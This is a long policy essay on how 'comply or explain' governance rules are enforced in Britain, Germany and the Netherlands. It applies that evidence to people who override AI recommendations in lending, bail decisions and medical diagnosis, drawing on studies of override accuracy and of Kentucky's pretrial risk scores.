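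KPMG also reports how investors respond to companies that criticise them for treating a departure as a failure. Investors say they have little choice while most explanations lack detail about the company. This is a fair defence, but boards have little reason to write candidly if investors will mark them down anyway, and investors who expect boilerplate are unlikely to read closely.

The FRC's remedy could replace one shortcut with another if advisers gave credit for every departure that came with a clear explanation, because a company can clearly explain a bad decision. The FRC also asks investors to consider whether the alternative suits the company better than the provision does, which takes more work than checking that the explanation is clear.

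It is also the weakest step in the theory. Investors can vote, sell their shares, and pay somebody else to read the explanations. But to judge an explanation, they need to know whether Ms Hallam's board would be worse off without her, and the company knows far more about this than they do. Investors can avoid the question by looking at the share price or by penalising every departure from the code. If they do either, the board gains nothing by telling them about the two candidates who turned it down.

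## What do regulators and courts do about a poor explanation?

Regulators and courts do very little unless the explanation is missing or false. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial markets, can fine a listed company that hides a departure from the governance code. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) judges the quality of companies' reasons but can only criticise bad ones. German courts have set aside shareholder votes because directors wrongly declared that their company followed the national code. Even in Germany, a true but weak reason carries much less risk.

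### What the British rule requires

The Cadbury Committee expected the London Stock Exchange to enforce disclosure. The FCA now does this, and its Listing Rules contain the duty to comply or explain. Under the FCA's *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* (2024), a listed company must state whether it followed every relevant provision of the code throughout the year. If not, it must identify the provisions it did not follow, say how long any continuing departure lasted, and give its reasons.

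The rule sets no standard for how good the reasons must be. This is odd, because the paragraph before it requires companies to write about the code's broad principles in a way that lets shareholders evaluate how the company has applied them. Calder Pumps, the invented company that kept its chair too long, could probably satisfy the rule by writing, "We have not complied with Provision 19 since March 2025 because the board considers that Ms Hallam's leadership remains in shareholders' interests." That statement gives the provision, the period and a reason, but shareholders learn almost nothing from it.

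Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can fine a company that breaks the Listing Rules, fine a director who was knowingly involved, or publish a censure. Calder Pumps would therefore risk these penalties if it claimed full compliance, but it breaks no rule by keeping Ms Hallam and saying so. Where a rule is binding, the FCA can act even if the company explains the breach. For example, a company that has stopped being independent of a controlling shareholder must disclose this and explain why, but the FCA may still take action against it.

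Auditors check only part of the statement. The Listing Rules require them to review what a company writes about seven provisions, most of which concern audit, risk and internal controls. The three most common departures in the FRC's 2026 review, including a chair's long tenure, all fall outside the seven. If a company publishes a separate governance statement, the *Companies Act 2006* also requires its auditors to say whether that statement contains certain information, which under the FCA's *DTR 7.2 Corporate governance statements* includes any departures and the reasons for them.

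A shareholder who finds a reason unconvincing has little basis for a legal claim. According to the UK government's *Modernising corporate reporting*, a consultation that closed on 30 November 2026, directors must compensate the company for losses caused by misleading statements or omissions in the main narrative part of the annual report only if they knew that a statement was untrue or misleading, were reckless about whether it was, or knew that an omission dishonestly concealed a material fact. Any of these is hard to prove when the explanation is a statement of the board's opinion.

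### Tesco and Carillion

Mayeputh and colleagues compared British law with that of Mauritius and concluded that British enforcement against weak explanations is "largely indirect and market-driven". Mauritian regulators have broad powers but have made little visible use of them against weak explanations. The paper's British cases include the scandals at the supermarket chain Tesco and the construction company Carillion.

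In September 2014 Tesco announced that it had overstated its expected half-year profit by about £250 million. The FCA found in 2017 that Tesco had committed market abuse by publishing a misleading trading update, and the company agreed to compensate investors. A Tesco subsidiary also agreed to pay £129 million to settle a criminal investigation.

Carillion collapsed in January 2018. The FRC fined its auditor, KPMG, £21 million in 2023. Eight years after the collapse, the FCA fined two of Carillion's former finance directors. According to City AM, they had known of serious financial trouble in the British business and failed to reflect it in company announcements.

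These penalties were for misleading financial information and bad auditing, not for the way either company explained a departure from the code. The two cases are therefore better evidence of how Britain enforces honest accounts than of how it enforces comply or explain.

### The FRC's two kinds of review

The FRC writes the code but has few powers over the companies that use it. It can fine auditors and ban them from working, but it can take enforcement action against company directors only if they belong to the accountancy profession, according to the Institute for Government's *Financial Reporting Council*. If Ms Hallam is an engineer, the FRC can't penalise her however bad the explanation is. The FRC also gets 40% of its income from voluntary contributions, some of them from companies.

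The FRC mostly gives advice. After it found many unsupported claims of full compliance in 2020, it published a report on how to explain departures better, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021) describes. Five years later it published more guidance.

The FRC's reviews of company accounts are more forceful. If its reviewers need more information to understand an annual report, they send the company a "substantive letter" asking for it.

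| | Governance reporting | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100 companies a year | 222 reviews in 2024/25 |
| Response to a weak passage | General criticism in an annual review | A letter to the company |
| Published result | Findings for the whole sample, with examples | The company's name, and whether it exchanged substantive letters with the FRC |
| Last resort | None | Asking a court to order corrected accounts |

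The FRC sent substantive letters after 37% of its accounts reviews in 2024/25, or about 82 letters, down from 47% the year before, according to Hoyle (2025), in *Corporate Reporting*. The share fell again in 2025/26, according to the FRC's *Annual review recognises continued high standards of corporate reporting* (2026).

The FRC takes the fall as a sign of better reporting, and it may be right. But it chooses which accounts to review partly by risk, so the share can also change because it has picked different companies. A letter is also only a question, and the company may have a good answer. Most of the questions concern technical matters such as cash flow statements and assets that have lost value, so the percentages don't measure how well companies explain departures from the code.

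They do show that the FRC can question individual companies in large numbers and publish the outcome. The FRC's *CRR Case Summaries and Entity-specific Press Notices* shows, for example, that it fully reviewed the recruitment company Hays's accounts for the year to June 2025 and exchanged no substantive letters with the company. No similar list exists for explanations. Shrives and Brennan, writing in Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, recommended that the FRC set up a body to monitor explanations, much as a review panel had overseen accounts. Such a body could write to Calder Pumps and ask what the board had done to find a new chair.

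### The regulator that Britain decided not to create

In 2018 an independent review by Sir John Kingman called the FRC "a rather ramshackle house" and recommended replacing it with a stronger regulator. The government agreed in 2019 and planned to replace it with the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority (ARGA). Under proposals from 2022, ARGA could have formally reviewed the whole annual report, including the governance statement, and taken action against directors who were not accountants.

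The government dropped the plan in January 2026. Mondaq's *Audit reform government abandons plans to consult on reforms* lists three reasons: the government wanted growth and fewer burdens on companies, it thought progress since 2018 had made major reform less necessary, and it was short of parliamentary time. A minister told the House of Lords in February that the FRC would not become ARGA "at present", according to Parallel Parliament's *Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority* (2026). The government still intends to put the FRC on a proper statutory footing but has set no date. Board Agenda's *Government kills off audit reform bill* (2026) reports that the FRC welcomed that intention and acknowledged gaps in its powers.

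Since then, policy has moved further towards flexibility. The UK government asked in its consultation how companies could make better use of their freedom to depart from the code. It also proposed to repeal several legal disclosure requirements on directors' pay, including one on whether the company has clawed back any bonuses. The code covers some of the same subjects, but companies can depart from its provisions if they explain why.

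### Germany: a false declaration can undo a vote

Since 2002, Section 161 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act has required the boards of listed companies to declare each year whether they follow the national code's recommendations. They have also had to explain any departure since 2009.

The Federal Court of Justice decided the leading case in February 2009. It was between Deutsche Bank and shareholders allied with the media entrepreneur Leo Kirch. Kirch himself was suing the bank and Rolf Breuer, its former chief executive, over an interview in which Breuer had cast doubt on Kirch's creditworthiness. Breuer had since become chair of the bank's supervisory board, which oversees its managers. The code recommended that supervisory boards tell shareholders about conflicts of interest and how they had handled them. Deutsche Bank declared that it followed this recommendation, but its supervisory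 board did not report Breuer's conflict.

The court held that the declaration was wrong and that directors who knew or should have known this had breached their duties by not correcting it. It set aside the shareholder votes that had formally approved the directors' conduct for the year.

Losing the approval harms directors' reputations more than their finances, because the approval is mainly a vote of confidence and doesn't protect them from claims for damages. The same court has also limited the ruling. Later in 2009, it required the breach to be more than a formality and to matter in the particular case. In 2018, it held that a wrong declaration is not a ground for challenging the election of supervisory board members.

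If Calder Pumps were German and the code there had a similar rule on tenure, its directors would be at legal risk for claiming to follow the rule while Ms Hallam stayed. If they admitted the departure but gave an empty reason, the declaration would still be true and a court would have much less to object to. German law therefore gives boards a much stronger motive to declare departures than to explain them well. Some boards now declare a departure "as a precaution" when they are unsure what a recommendation means.

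### The Netherlands: a committee that reports

The Dutch rely more on publicity. Their law requires listed companies to report on how they follow the national code, and a monitoring committee set up in 2004 publishes reports on compliance. The committee can't fine anyone. In its early years, its main task was to find parts of the code that needed improvement. The Dutch financial markets regulator checked that each annual report contained a governance statement but did not assess the statement's quality.

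Dutch courts take the code seriously. In a 2010 dispute over the chip-equipment maker ASM International, the Supreme Court treated it as an expression of general legal opinion about how companies should behave. But courts use the code to judge whether directors acted properly, and they do so only when somebody sues.

The committee's early reports had no visible effect on explanations. The Dutch companies in the 2005–2009 sample described earlier each reported almost six departures a year. They gave a specific reason for about 39% of these, a generic reason for 46% and no reason for 13%. These shares did not change significantly over the five years. This is discouraging for the FRC, whose governance reviews work in much the same way.

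### Did legal backing help?

European law has required listed companies to explain departures from a governance code since a 2006 directive, but member states differed in who checked the explanations. The consultancy RiskMetrics studied these arrangements for the European Commission in 2009 and found overwhelming support for comply or explain among regulators, companies and investors. But only a quarter of respondents thought that companies' governance disclosures, and their explanations in particular, were good enough. The Commission's 2011 green paper, which drew on the study, reported that over 60% of departures lacked a sufficient explanation.

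There is no clear evidence that putting the duty in a statute improved the reasons companies gave. Dutch law backed the Dutch code, while the British code depended mainly on the Listing Rules. Yet 39% of the Dutch explanations were specific, close to the 40% to 45% that Shrives and Brennan found in Britain. The comparison is rough because the studies used different definitions. The Dutch companies also had about three times as many departures to explain as the British companies that reported any, and may have taken less care over each. Still, a statute is unlikely to improve explanations if the regulator only checks that a statement exists.

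In the green paper, the Commission asked whether monitoring bodies should be able to check how informative explanations were and make companies complete them. Its eventual recommendation, in 2014, was milder and not binding. It asked companies to cover these points for every departure:

- how they had departed from the code, and why
- how the company had reached the decision
- when they expected to comply, if the departure was temporary
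- what they had done instead, and how that served the purpose of the code

It also asked member states to monitor explanations effectively, but within their existing arrangements.

The point about how the company reached its decision goes beyond the FRC's list of what a good explanation contains. Calder Pumps would have to tell shareholders whether Ms Hallam took part in the discussion of her own future. That information is useful to them, and a board would find it awkward to make up.

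### Would stricter policing help?

Mayeputh and colleagues want the quality of explanations to be a matter of legal accountability, with clearer benchmarks and stronger enforcement. The argument for this is that somebody has to police the explanations, and Shrives and Brennan thought investors were too apathetic to do it.

They also warned that if Britain moved to "comply or else", companies might misreport their compliance or comply only in appearance. According to the UK government, the London Stock Exchange Group believes that companies on AIM, its market for smaller, growing companies, have already felt compelled to comply with their chosen codes. In June 2026 the exchange proposed to end code-based reporting on AIM. Companies would instead describe their approach to five subjects, including the make-up of the board and directors' pay.

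The exchange wants companies to list on its markets, so it has an interest in lighter rules. The FRC also found in 2026 that the small companies it reviewed, which do report against the British code, departed from it slightly more often than others. Some explained their departures concisely and well. Small companies can evidently use the freedom to depart, at least under a regulator that doesn't punish them for it.

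False claims of compliance are common in Britain, and a company that expects to get away with one has little reason to write an honest explanation. A real chance of a fine for false claims would change that. Some boards would comply against their better judgement, but others would admit to departures that they now hide.

Judging whether a reason is good enough is riskier. If the FRC could reject Calder Pumps' explanation, the board would in effect need the FRC's permission to keep Ms Hallam, and many boards would replace her to avoid the argument. The FRC also knows much less about the company than the directors do.

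The Commission's idea from 2011 avoids much of this problem. A regulator could insist that an explanation contain the facts shareholders need, and leave them to judge the reason. The FRC already does roughly this in its letters about accounts. Boards might answer such letters with longer boilerplate, and there is little evidence either way. But the FRC has the resources to find out, since 39 companies in its latest governance sample reported a departure, fewer than half the number of reviews that led to a substantive letter about accounts in 2024/25.

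## How far does the evidence from companies carry over to AI advice?

The poor record of company explanations carries over to AI advice quite well. If anything, it understates the problem, because staff who override software have to write far more reasons than boards do, and fewer people read them. The case for letting people depart from the default carries over less well. Researchers disagree about whether following a governance code makes a company more valuable, so a board that departs from one isn't going against a proven record. An AI system may have a proven record, and in much of the recent research, people who overrode one were wrong more often than right.

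### One rule for everyone, one recommendation for one person

The drafters of a governance code write each provision for hundreds of companies, knowing that it will suit some of them badly. A board can therefore reasonably begin an explanation by saying that its situation is unusual. The loan officer who approved the electrician can rely less on that argument, because the software's recommendation already took his income, debts and missed payments into account. She has to point to something that the software lacked or weighed wrongly, which is a more demanding but clearer standard than a board faces.

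The lack of public debate, however, is a reason to defer less to the bank's 10% cut-off than to the Cadbury Code. Companies could comment on the Code in draft, but nobody outside the bank has debated the cut-off. A default that has had so little scrutiny deserves deference only if somebody has tested how well it works.

### Nine hundred reasons a year

British companies that departed from the code in 2004/5 gave about two explanations each. If the loan officer handles 40 applications a day and overrides the software on one in ten, she would write about 900 reasons a year and have about eleven minutes for each application, including any writing. Some officials override much more often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a study in which judges followed an algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time.

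Boards have months to prepare and lawyers to help them, yet they still produce boilerplate explanations. Someone with eleven minutes is unlikely to do better, and may also stop overriding the AI. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, reports that people with very little time to decide tend to follow the algorithm.

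After a few hundred overrides, the bank can count how many of the loans went bad and judge its officers by their results as well as their written explanations. Calder Pumps can't make a similar comparison, because nobody can rerun its year with a different chair. The bank's count will be incomplete, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Who reads the file

Journalists and academics can scrutinize the explanations a company publishes, but not reasons that stay in a bank's files. In *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) notes that when a system's developers are the only people who evaluate it and decide what to change, they have a conflict of interest and no outside body can make them act. A bank that reads only its own staff's reasons is in a similar position. It might do nothing even after learning that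 officers keep overriding the cut-off for applicants with guarantors.

In some ways, a private reader may still check explanations better than shareholders do. Most shareholders own too little of a company to gain much from studying its explanations, but the credit manager works for the bank that would bear the whole loss on a bad loan. The officer can also write candidly about the electrician's illness, which the bank could hardly publish. So secrecy makes it harder for the public to hold the bank to account, but interferes less with the bank's supervision of its officers.

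### Nothing to argue with

The nine-year provision exists to keep a chair independent, so Calder Pumps could answer it by having Mr Reyes review Ms Hallam's performance. A score of 14% gives the loan officer much less to answer. Barot points out that checking a number and proposing a better one usually means repeating the calculation behind it. Barot cites a 1999 study by Goodwin and Fildes in which people given marketing forecasts tended to ignore reliable ones, and did no better than the system when they tried to correct them.

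Some systems list the main factors behind a score, and American lenders must already give refused applicants specific reasons, according to O'Shaughnessy. If the screen shows "missed payments", the officer can reply that the applicant was in hospital. But O'Shaughnessy warns that techniques for explaining complex models can be inaccurate, so the officer might carefully rebut a factor that barely affected the score.

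An officer who can't see why the software made a recommendation is more tempted to enter "officer judgement" as her reason for overriding it. This matters much less when she knows a decisive fact that the software could not have used.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of such a fact in 1954. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would then disregard the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to be worth including.

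The electrician's hospital stay is a good reason for the loan officer to override the AI's recommendation. But people also mistake irrelevant details for good reasons. An applicant's firm handshake, or a sad story about a former business partner, can feel just as decisive as a hospital stay and predict nothing about repayment.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether bail judges in a large American city improved on an algorithm's recommendations when they overrode them. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same overall release rate, so that a judge could not do better just by jailing more people. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, the overrides raised the rate at which defendants missed court or were arrested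 again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not have identified them. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and they jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

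This is encouraging for comply or explain because a reader can distinguish a reason like "starts drug treatment on Monday" from one like "lives out of state". But *Man and machine* notes that the sample contained only 62 judges, and the evidence on why some did better is only suggestive. A judge influenced by race would also be unlikely to give it as a written reason.

### How often overrides are right

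Override precision is the share of overrides in which the human was right and the system wrong. For yes-or-no questions where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides improve results only if their precision is above 50%. Suppose software gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and a person overrides it 100 times. If 60 of the overrides are right, the number of correct decisions rises to 820. If only 40 are right, it falls to 780.

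In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general version of this result and apply it to seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column below is derived from their counts of cases in which the AI disagreed with a clinician's initial diagnosis and the clinician kept it.

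| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Override precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

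Clinicians with AI beat the AI alone only on the three tasks where clinicians without AI were already at least slightly better than it. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI systems, and the one on spinal X-rays had only 12 images, so the individual figures should be treated with caution. But the pattern matches a much larger body of work. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI generally did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination gained 0.46 standard deviations when the human alone was better and lost 0.54 when the AI alone was better.

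People can trust AI advice too little as well as too much. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. People changed their minds only 34% of the time when the AI correctly disagreed with them, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it wrongly disagreed. Since the AI was right in most disagreements, these averages imply that people were right in only about 43% of the cases where they overrode it.

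The same paper also tested having a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settle any disagreement between the AI and the first person. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. Even so, the averages imply that when both people disagreed with the AI, they were right only about half the time. The method also required a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

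Doctors using language models have produced similar results. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, found that they diagnosed 82% to 85% of cases correctly with a collaborative AI system and 75% with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, although its lead over the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant. In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues concluded that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having them correct its errors will probably make the results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care* (2026) reports that two of the four have business interests in AI, and that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Emanuel and colleagues also point out that most of the studies predate reasoning models, which would strengthen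 their case.

Yet people do know things that AI systems don't. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups combining human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than all-human or all-AI groups, because people and AI systems make different mistakes. So people have useful information, and the weak point is their decision about when to trust it over the system.

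Practice with feedback might help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 106 experiments and found that only ten included conditions that told people the right answer afterwards. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better partner alone. When they got both, the combination tended to do better than that partner, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. No experiment had varied the feedback deliberately, so this is only a correlation. Still, the bank could easily tell the loan officer which of her overrides turned out badly.

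These results support following the system's recommendation by default, but only where someone has shown that the system outperforms its users. A governance code lacks this kind of support for its own defaults. On the colorectal task, a rule that discouraged overrides would have made the diagnoses worse.

Loans also need a different test, because most applicants with a 14% risk of default would repay anyway. If the officer approves 100 of them, the software predicts 14 defaults. Fewer than 14 would suggest that she has information the software lacks, and 10 or fewer would meet the credit committee's standard.

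### What accuracy cannot settle

A good forecasting record supports the 14% estimate but not the 10% cut-off. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms* (2026) makes the related point that accuracy may not be a judicial system's most important goal, and that judges should have more discretion when the algorithm lacks morally relevant information.

The cut-off is much like a provision in a governance code, because a committee chose it in advance for everyone. If the loan officer disputes only the cut-off, as she would if the electrician's brother had guaranteed the loan, the model's accuracy is not a reason to reject her override. The evidence from companies applies to this kind of override almost unchanged.

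### When a language model writes the reason

Boilerplate used to be easy to recognise because specific prose took effort. A language model can now turn the officer's one word, "override", into four fluent sentences about the electrician's recovering income. It could write Calder Pumps' specific explanation just as easily. Most of the characteristics on which Shrives and Brennan scored company explanations, such as length, readability and originality, would then be very weak evidence of whether anybody had thought about the decision.

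Research on medical writing gives some idea of what to expect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed studies of clinicians working with language models and found that documentation quality improved while factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%. A reader who takes good writing as a sign of care could be misled. Barot describes a model that often reached the right diagnosis from medical images but misread the images when justifying it, so even a correct decision can come with a false reason.

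Drafting help can be useful. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a 2026 study of end-of-life care, health professionals rated explanations for medical validity. An estimated 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised scored at least 4, compared with 65% of the explanations physicians wrote alone and 53% of the unrevised drafts. These explanations were not reasons for overriding AI recommendations, and a physician writing about a dying patient has more cause to revise carefully than a loan officer with 39 other applications. But if the officer dictates "in hospital two years ago, steady invoices since" and a model tidies it up, the bank gets a readable reason and she saves a few minutes.

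The override reasons most worth collecting contain something that only the officer could have supplied. A model that drafts the officer's reason from the applicant's file can only use information the bank already has, and the hospital stay wasn't in the file. If the model does find a decisive fact in the file, perhaps in a scanned letter that the scoring software ignored, the bank should give that letter to the scoring software.

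## What happened where officials had to give reasons for overriding an algorithm?

Officials' use of overrides varied widely. In Kentucky, judges had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation to release a defendant without money bail, and the typical judge rejected it about two thirds of the time. In Poland, job-centre staff had to type a justification before changing the category that software had given an unemployed person, and they did so in 0.58% of cases. A duty to give reasons evidently doesn't determine how often officials override. The effort of giving a reason and who gets blamed when a decision turns out badly probably matter more.

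### A reason by telephone

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer who works for the court interviews the defendant and telephones a judge. The judge listens for a few minutes and decides whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail, even though they haven't been convicted. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

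Kentucky has long used a risk score in these decisions. The version in use from March 2011 to June 2013 was a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. For example, a defendant got seven points for a new charge while another case was pending and one point for an earlier felony conviction. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk of missing court or being rearrested, 6 to 13 meant moderate risk, and 14 to 24 meant high risk. The judge heard the risk level but not the score.

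At first the algorithm only predicted each defendant's risk. In June 2011 a new state law, which legislators hoped would reduce the jail population, added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

This was a large change to ask of judges, who had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases, while about 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate groups. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing habits would have been a score of 4. The legislature chose 14, which is the same sort of choice as the bank's 10% in the loan example.

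A judge who disagreed had to give the officer a reason. According to Albright, this could be as simple as saying "flight risk" on the phone.

The checklist already estimated the risk that a defendant would fail to appear, so a judge who answered "flight risk" was only disagreeing with the score without explaining why. "His brother says he is leaving for Mexico on Tuesday" would have been a reason, because the checklist had no question about travel plans.

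Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' section on *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), courts "shall" release defendants who pose a low or moderate risk, but the section doesn't require a written reason for demanding money bail from a low-risk defendant. A court must give its reasons in a written order if it refuses to release someone under a different rule, which gives jailed defendants a credit of $100 a day towards their bail.

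Another section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes does require documented reasons. For some drug charges that can end in probation, courts must release defendants without money bail unless they find a risk of flight or danger, and they must document their reasons if they refuse. Comparing these cases with similar drug charges outside the rule might show whether documenting a reason affects courts' decisions, although the two groups would differ in other ways.

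The Intercept (2020) reported that Kentucky had no oversight of how judges used the scores and no penalties for ignoring them. Judges could depart from the default if they stated a reason, but nobody checked those reasons. The pretrial officer who heard them worked for the court and was in no position to reject them, and a bad reason had no consequences.

### Four points out of 37

Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, was the first to study the effects of the 2011 law. In a later brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared actual release rates with those that full compliance would have produced. Before the law, 63% of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released before trial. The rate would have risen to 100% if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose to 67%.

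Within a couple of years, according to Stevenson and Doleac, even that gain had disappeared and the release rate was lower than before the reform. The Intercept describes a slower decline, with more than half of the initial benefit gone by the beginning of 2016. The two accounts may be using different measures, such as actual release and release without money bail, but both describe judges gradually returning to their old habits.

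The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. (The match with the 37 points above is a coincidence.) Some judges granted it to more than 70% of these defendants and others to almost none, although they all had the same checklist, default and duty to give a reason.

### What the recommendation changed

Albright studied the same law and found that it had a large effect. The study covers about 131,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, and the checklist did not change during that time. This is unusual because most organisations introduce a prediction and a recommendation together, so nobody can tell which one changed people's decisions.

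Low- and moderate-risk defendants gained a recommendation in June 2011 and high-risk defendants did not, so the simplest comparison is between these two groups. Judges had been releasing about 31% of the low- and moderate-risk group without money bail. That share rose by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half, with no similar rise in the high-risk group.

Albright then compared defendants with 13 points, who got the recommendation, to those with 14, who were nearly equally risky but did not get it. After the law, defendants with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Part of this gap had other causes. Judges heard "moderate" for a defendant with 13 points and "high" for one with 14, and defendants just above the line were also more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. But both differences existed before June 2011, when the gap was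 6.5 percentage points. Albright's estimate of the recommendation's effect is therefore the increase in the gap, 6.2 percentage points.

The estimate needed another correction because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated how many by using the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 were released without money bail, so this is a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions for marginal cases.

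The checklist had changed in March 2011, leaving less than three months of data from before the law, and the estimate of the earlier gap is much less precise than that of the later one. But the result also held for people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors at all, where the risk level could hardly have given the judge any information. Judges had been releasing 66% of them without money bail, and the share rose by about 15 points after the law.

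### Somebody else to blame

Albright suggests that the judges released more of these defendants because the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a release that went wrong, not because they had learned anything new about the defendants.

In the study's model, a judge compares two expected costs. Money bail may keep the defendant in jail, which the judge regards as costly to some degree. Release without money bail may lead to a new crime or a missed court date, for which the public will blame the judge. The judge demands money if

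chance of detention × cost of detention < chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct.

Suppose that money bail would give a defendant a 50% chance of staying in jail, and that the judge rates the harm of jailing her at 2. The expected harm of demanding money is then 1. If released, she has a 15% chance of misconduct, for which the judge would face blame rated at 10, so the expected blame is 1.5 and the judge demands money. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. Her risk is still 15%, but the judge can point to the recommendation if she commits misconduct, so the blame falls to 5. The expected blame drops to 0.75, which is less than the expected harm of demanding money, and the judge releases her.

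Most judges already knew the risk levels before the 2011 law, so the law should have changed little if recommendations worked only by informing judges. Lenient decisions rose instead, which fits the blame model better. Albright also cites reports of New York judges who routinely told the courtroom that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

In the model, a judge who releases somebody against a recommendation also takes on more blame than if there had been no recommendation. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

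### How both findings can be true

The two results largely measure different things, though one makes the Kentucky law sound like a failure and the other like a success. Stevenson and Doleac's four points refer to people getting out of jail. Albright's results refer to people getting out without having to pay, and a defendant who can afford bail gets out either way.

Before the law, judges released about 31 of every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and about 32 others got out by paying, for a total of 63. After the law, judges released about 46 without money bail, but the total rose only to 67. So about 15 more people per 100 got lenient terms, and most of them would probably have paid bail and been released under the old rules. These numbers are approximate because the two studies used somewhat different samples.

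The recommendation changed some of the judges' decisions but left most as they were. The relative increase of 30% to 40% meant that, near the cut-off, about 22 defendants in 100 got lenient terms, where 16 would have before. Judges still overrode the recommendation for the other 78.

Neither study isolates the effect of the duty to give a reason. The duty began on the same day as the recommendation and applied to the same defendants, so Albright's estimate includes any effect the duty had. Perhaps a few judges released people because they didn't want to explain themselves to a pretrial officer. I expect this effect to be small, since a reason can be as short as "flight risk", but we can't test this because no judges received the recommendation without the duty.

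### Why Kentucky's judges kept overriding

A judge's mistakes are visible only when they involve releasing someone. A robbery by a released defendant may be in the newspaper, but nobody will ever know that a jailed defendant would have gone home and turned up for trial. Kentucky elects its trial judges, and Stevenson and Doleac argue that elected judges have a strong incentive to avoid looking soft on crime. The algorithm's recommendation reduced the blame judges faced for releasing someone, but they still faced almost none for jailing the same person.

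They contrast Kentucky with New Jersey, where jail populations fell steeply after a bail reform that included a risk assessment. New Jersey's governor appoints its judges, and two successive governors supported the reform. This fits the argument about incentives, but New Jersey changed much else about bail at the same time.

Elections cannot be the only reason judges override recommendations for leniency, because judges in Virginia often did so too, and the legislature appoints them. In 2002, Virginia adopted a tool to identify the lowest-risk quarter of non-violent offenders for lighter punishment than the sentencing guidelines recommended. The median judge followed the tool's recommendation for about 40% of these offenders, and the strictest judges for about 20%. The share of eligible offenders who got the lighter punishment went from 34% to 33% after the tool was adopted. Stevenson and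 Doleac think that judges who need reappointment by politicians face pressure similar to that on elected judges, though some may have had too few alternatives to jail in their area.

Judges may also distrust the score itself. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of judges' pretrial decisions, starts from the problem that a score that misrepresents risk can damage the legitimacy of the official who relies on it. A judge with this worry has a good motive to override the score, but giving "flight risk" as the reason would hide that motive just as it hides a bad one.

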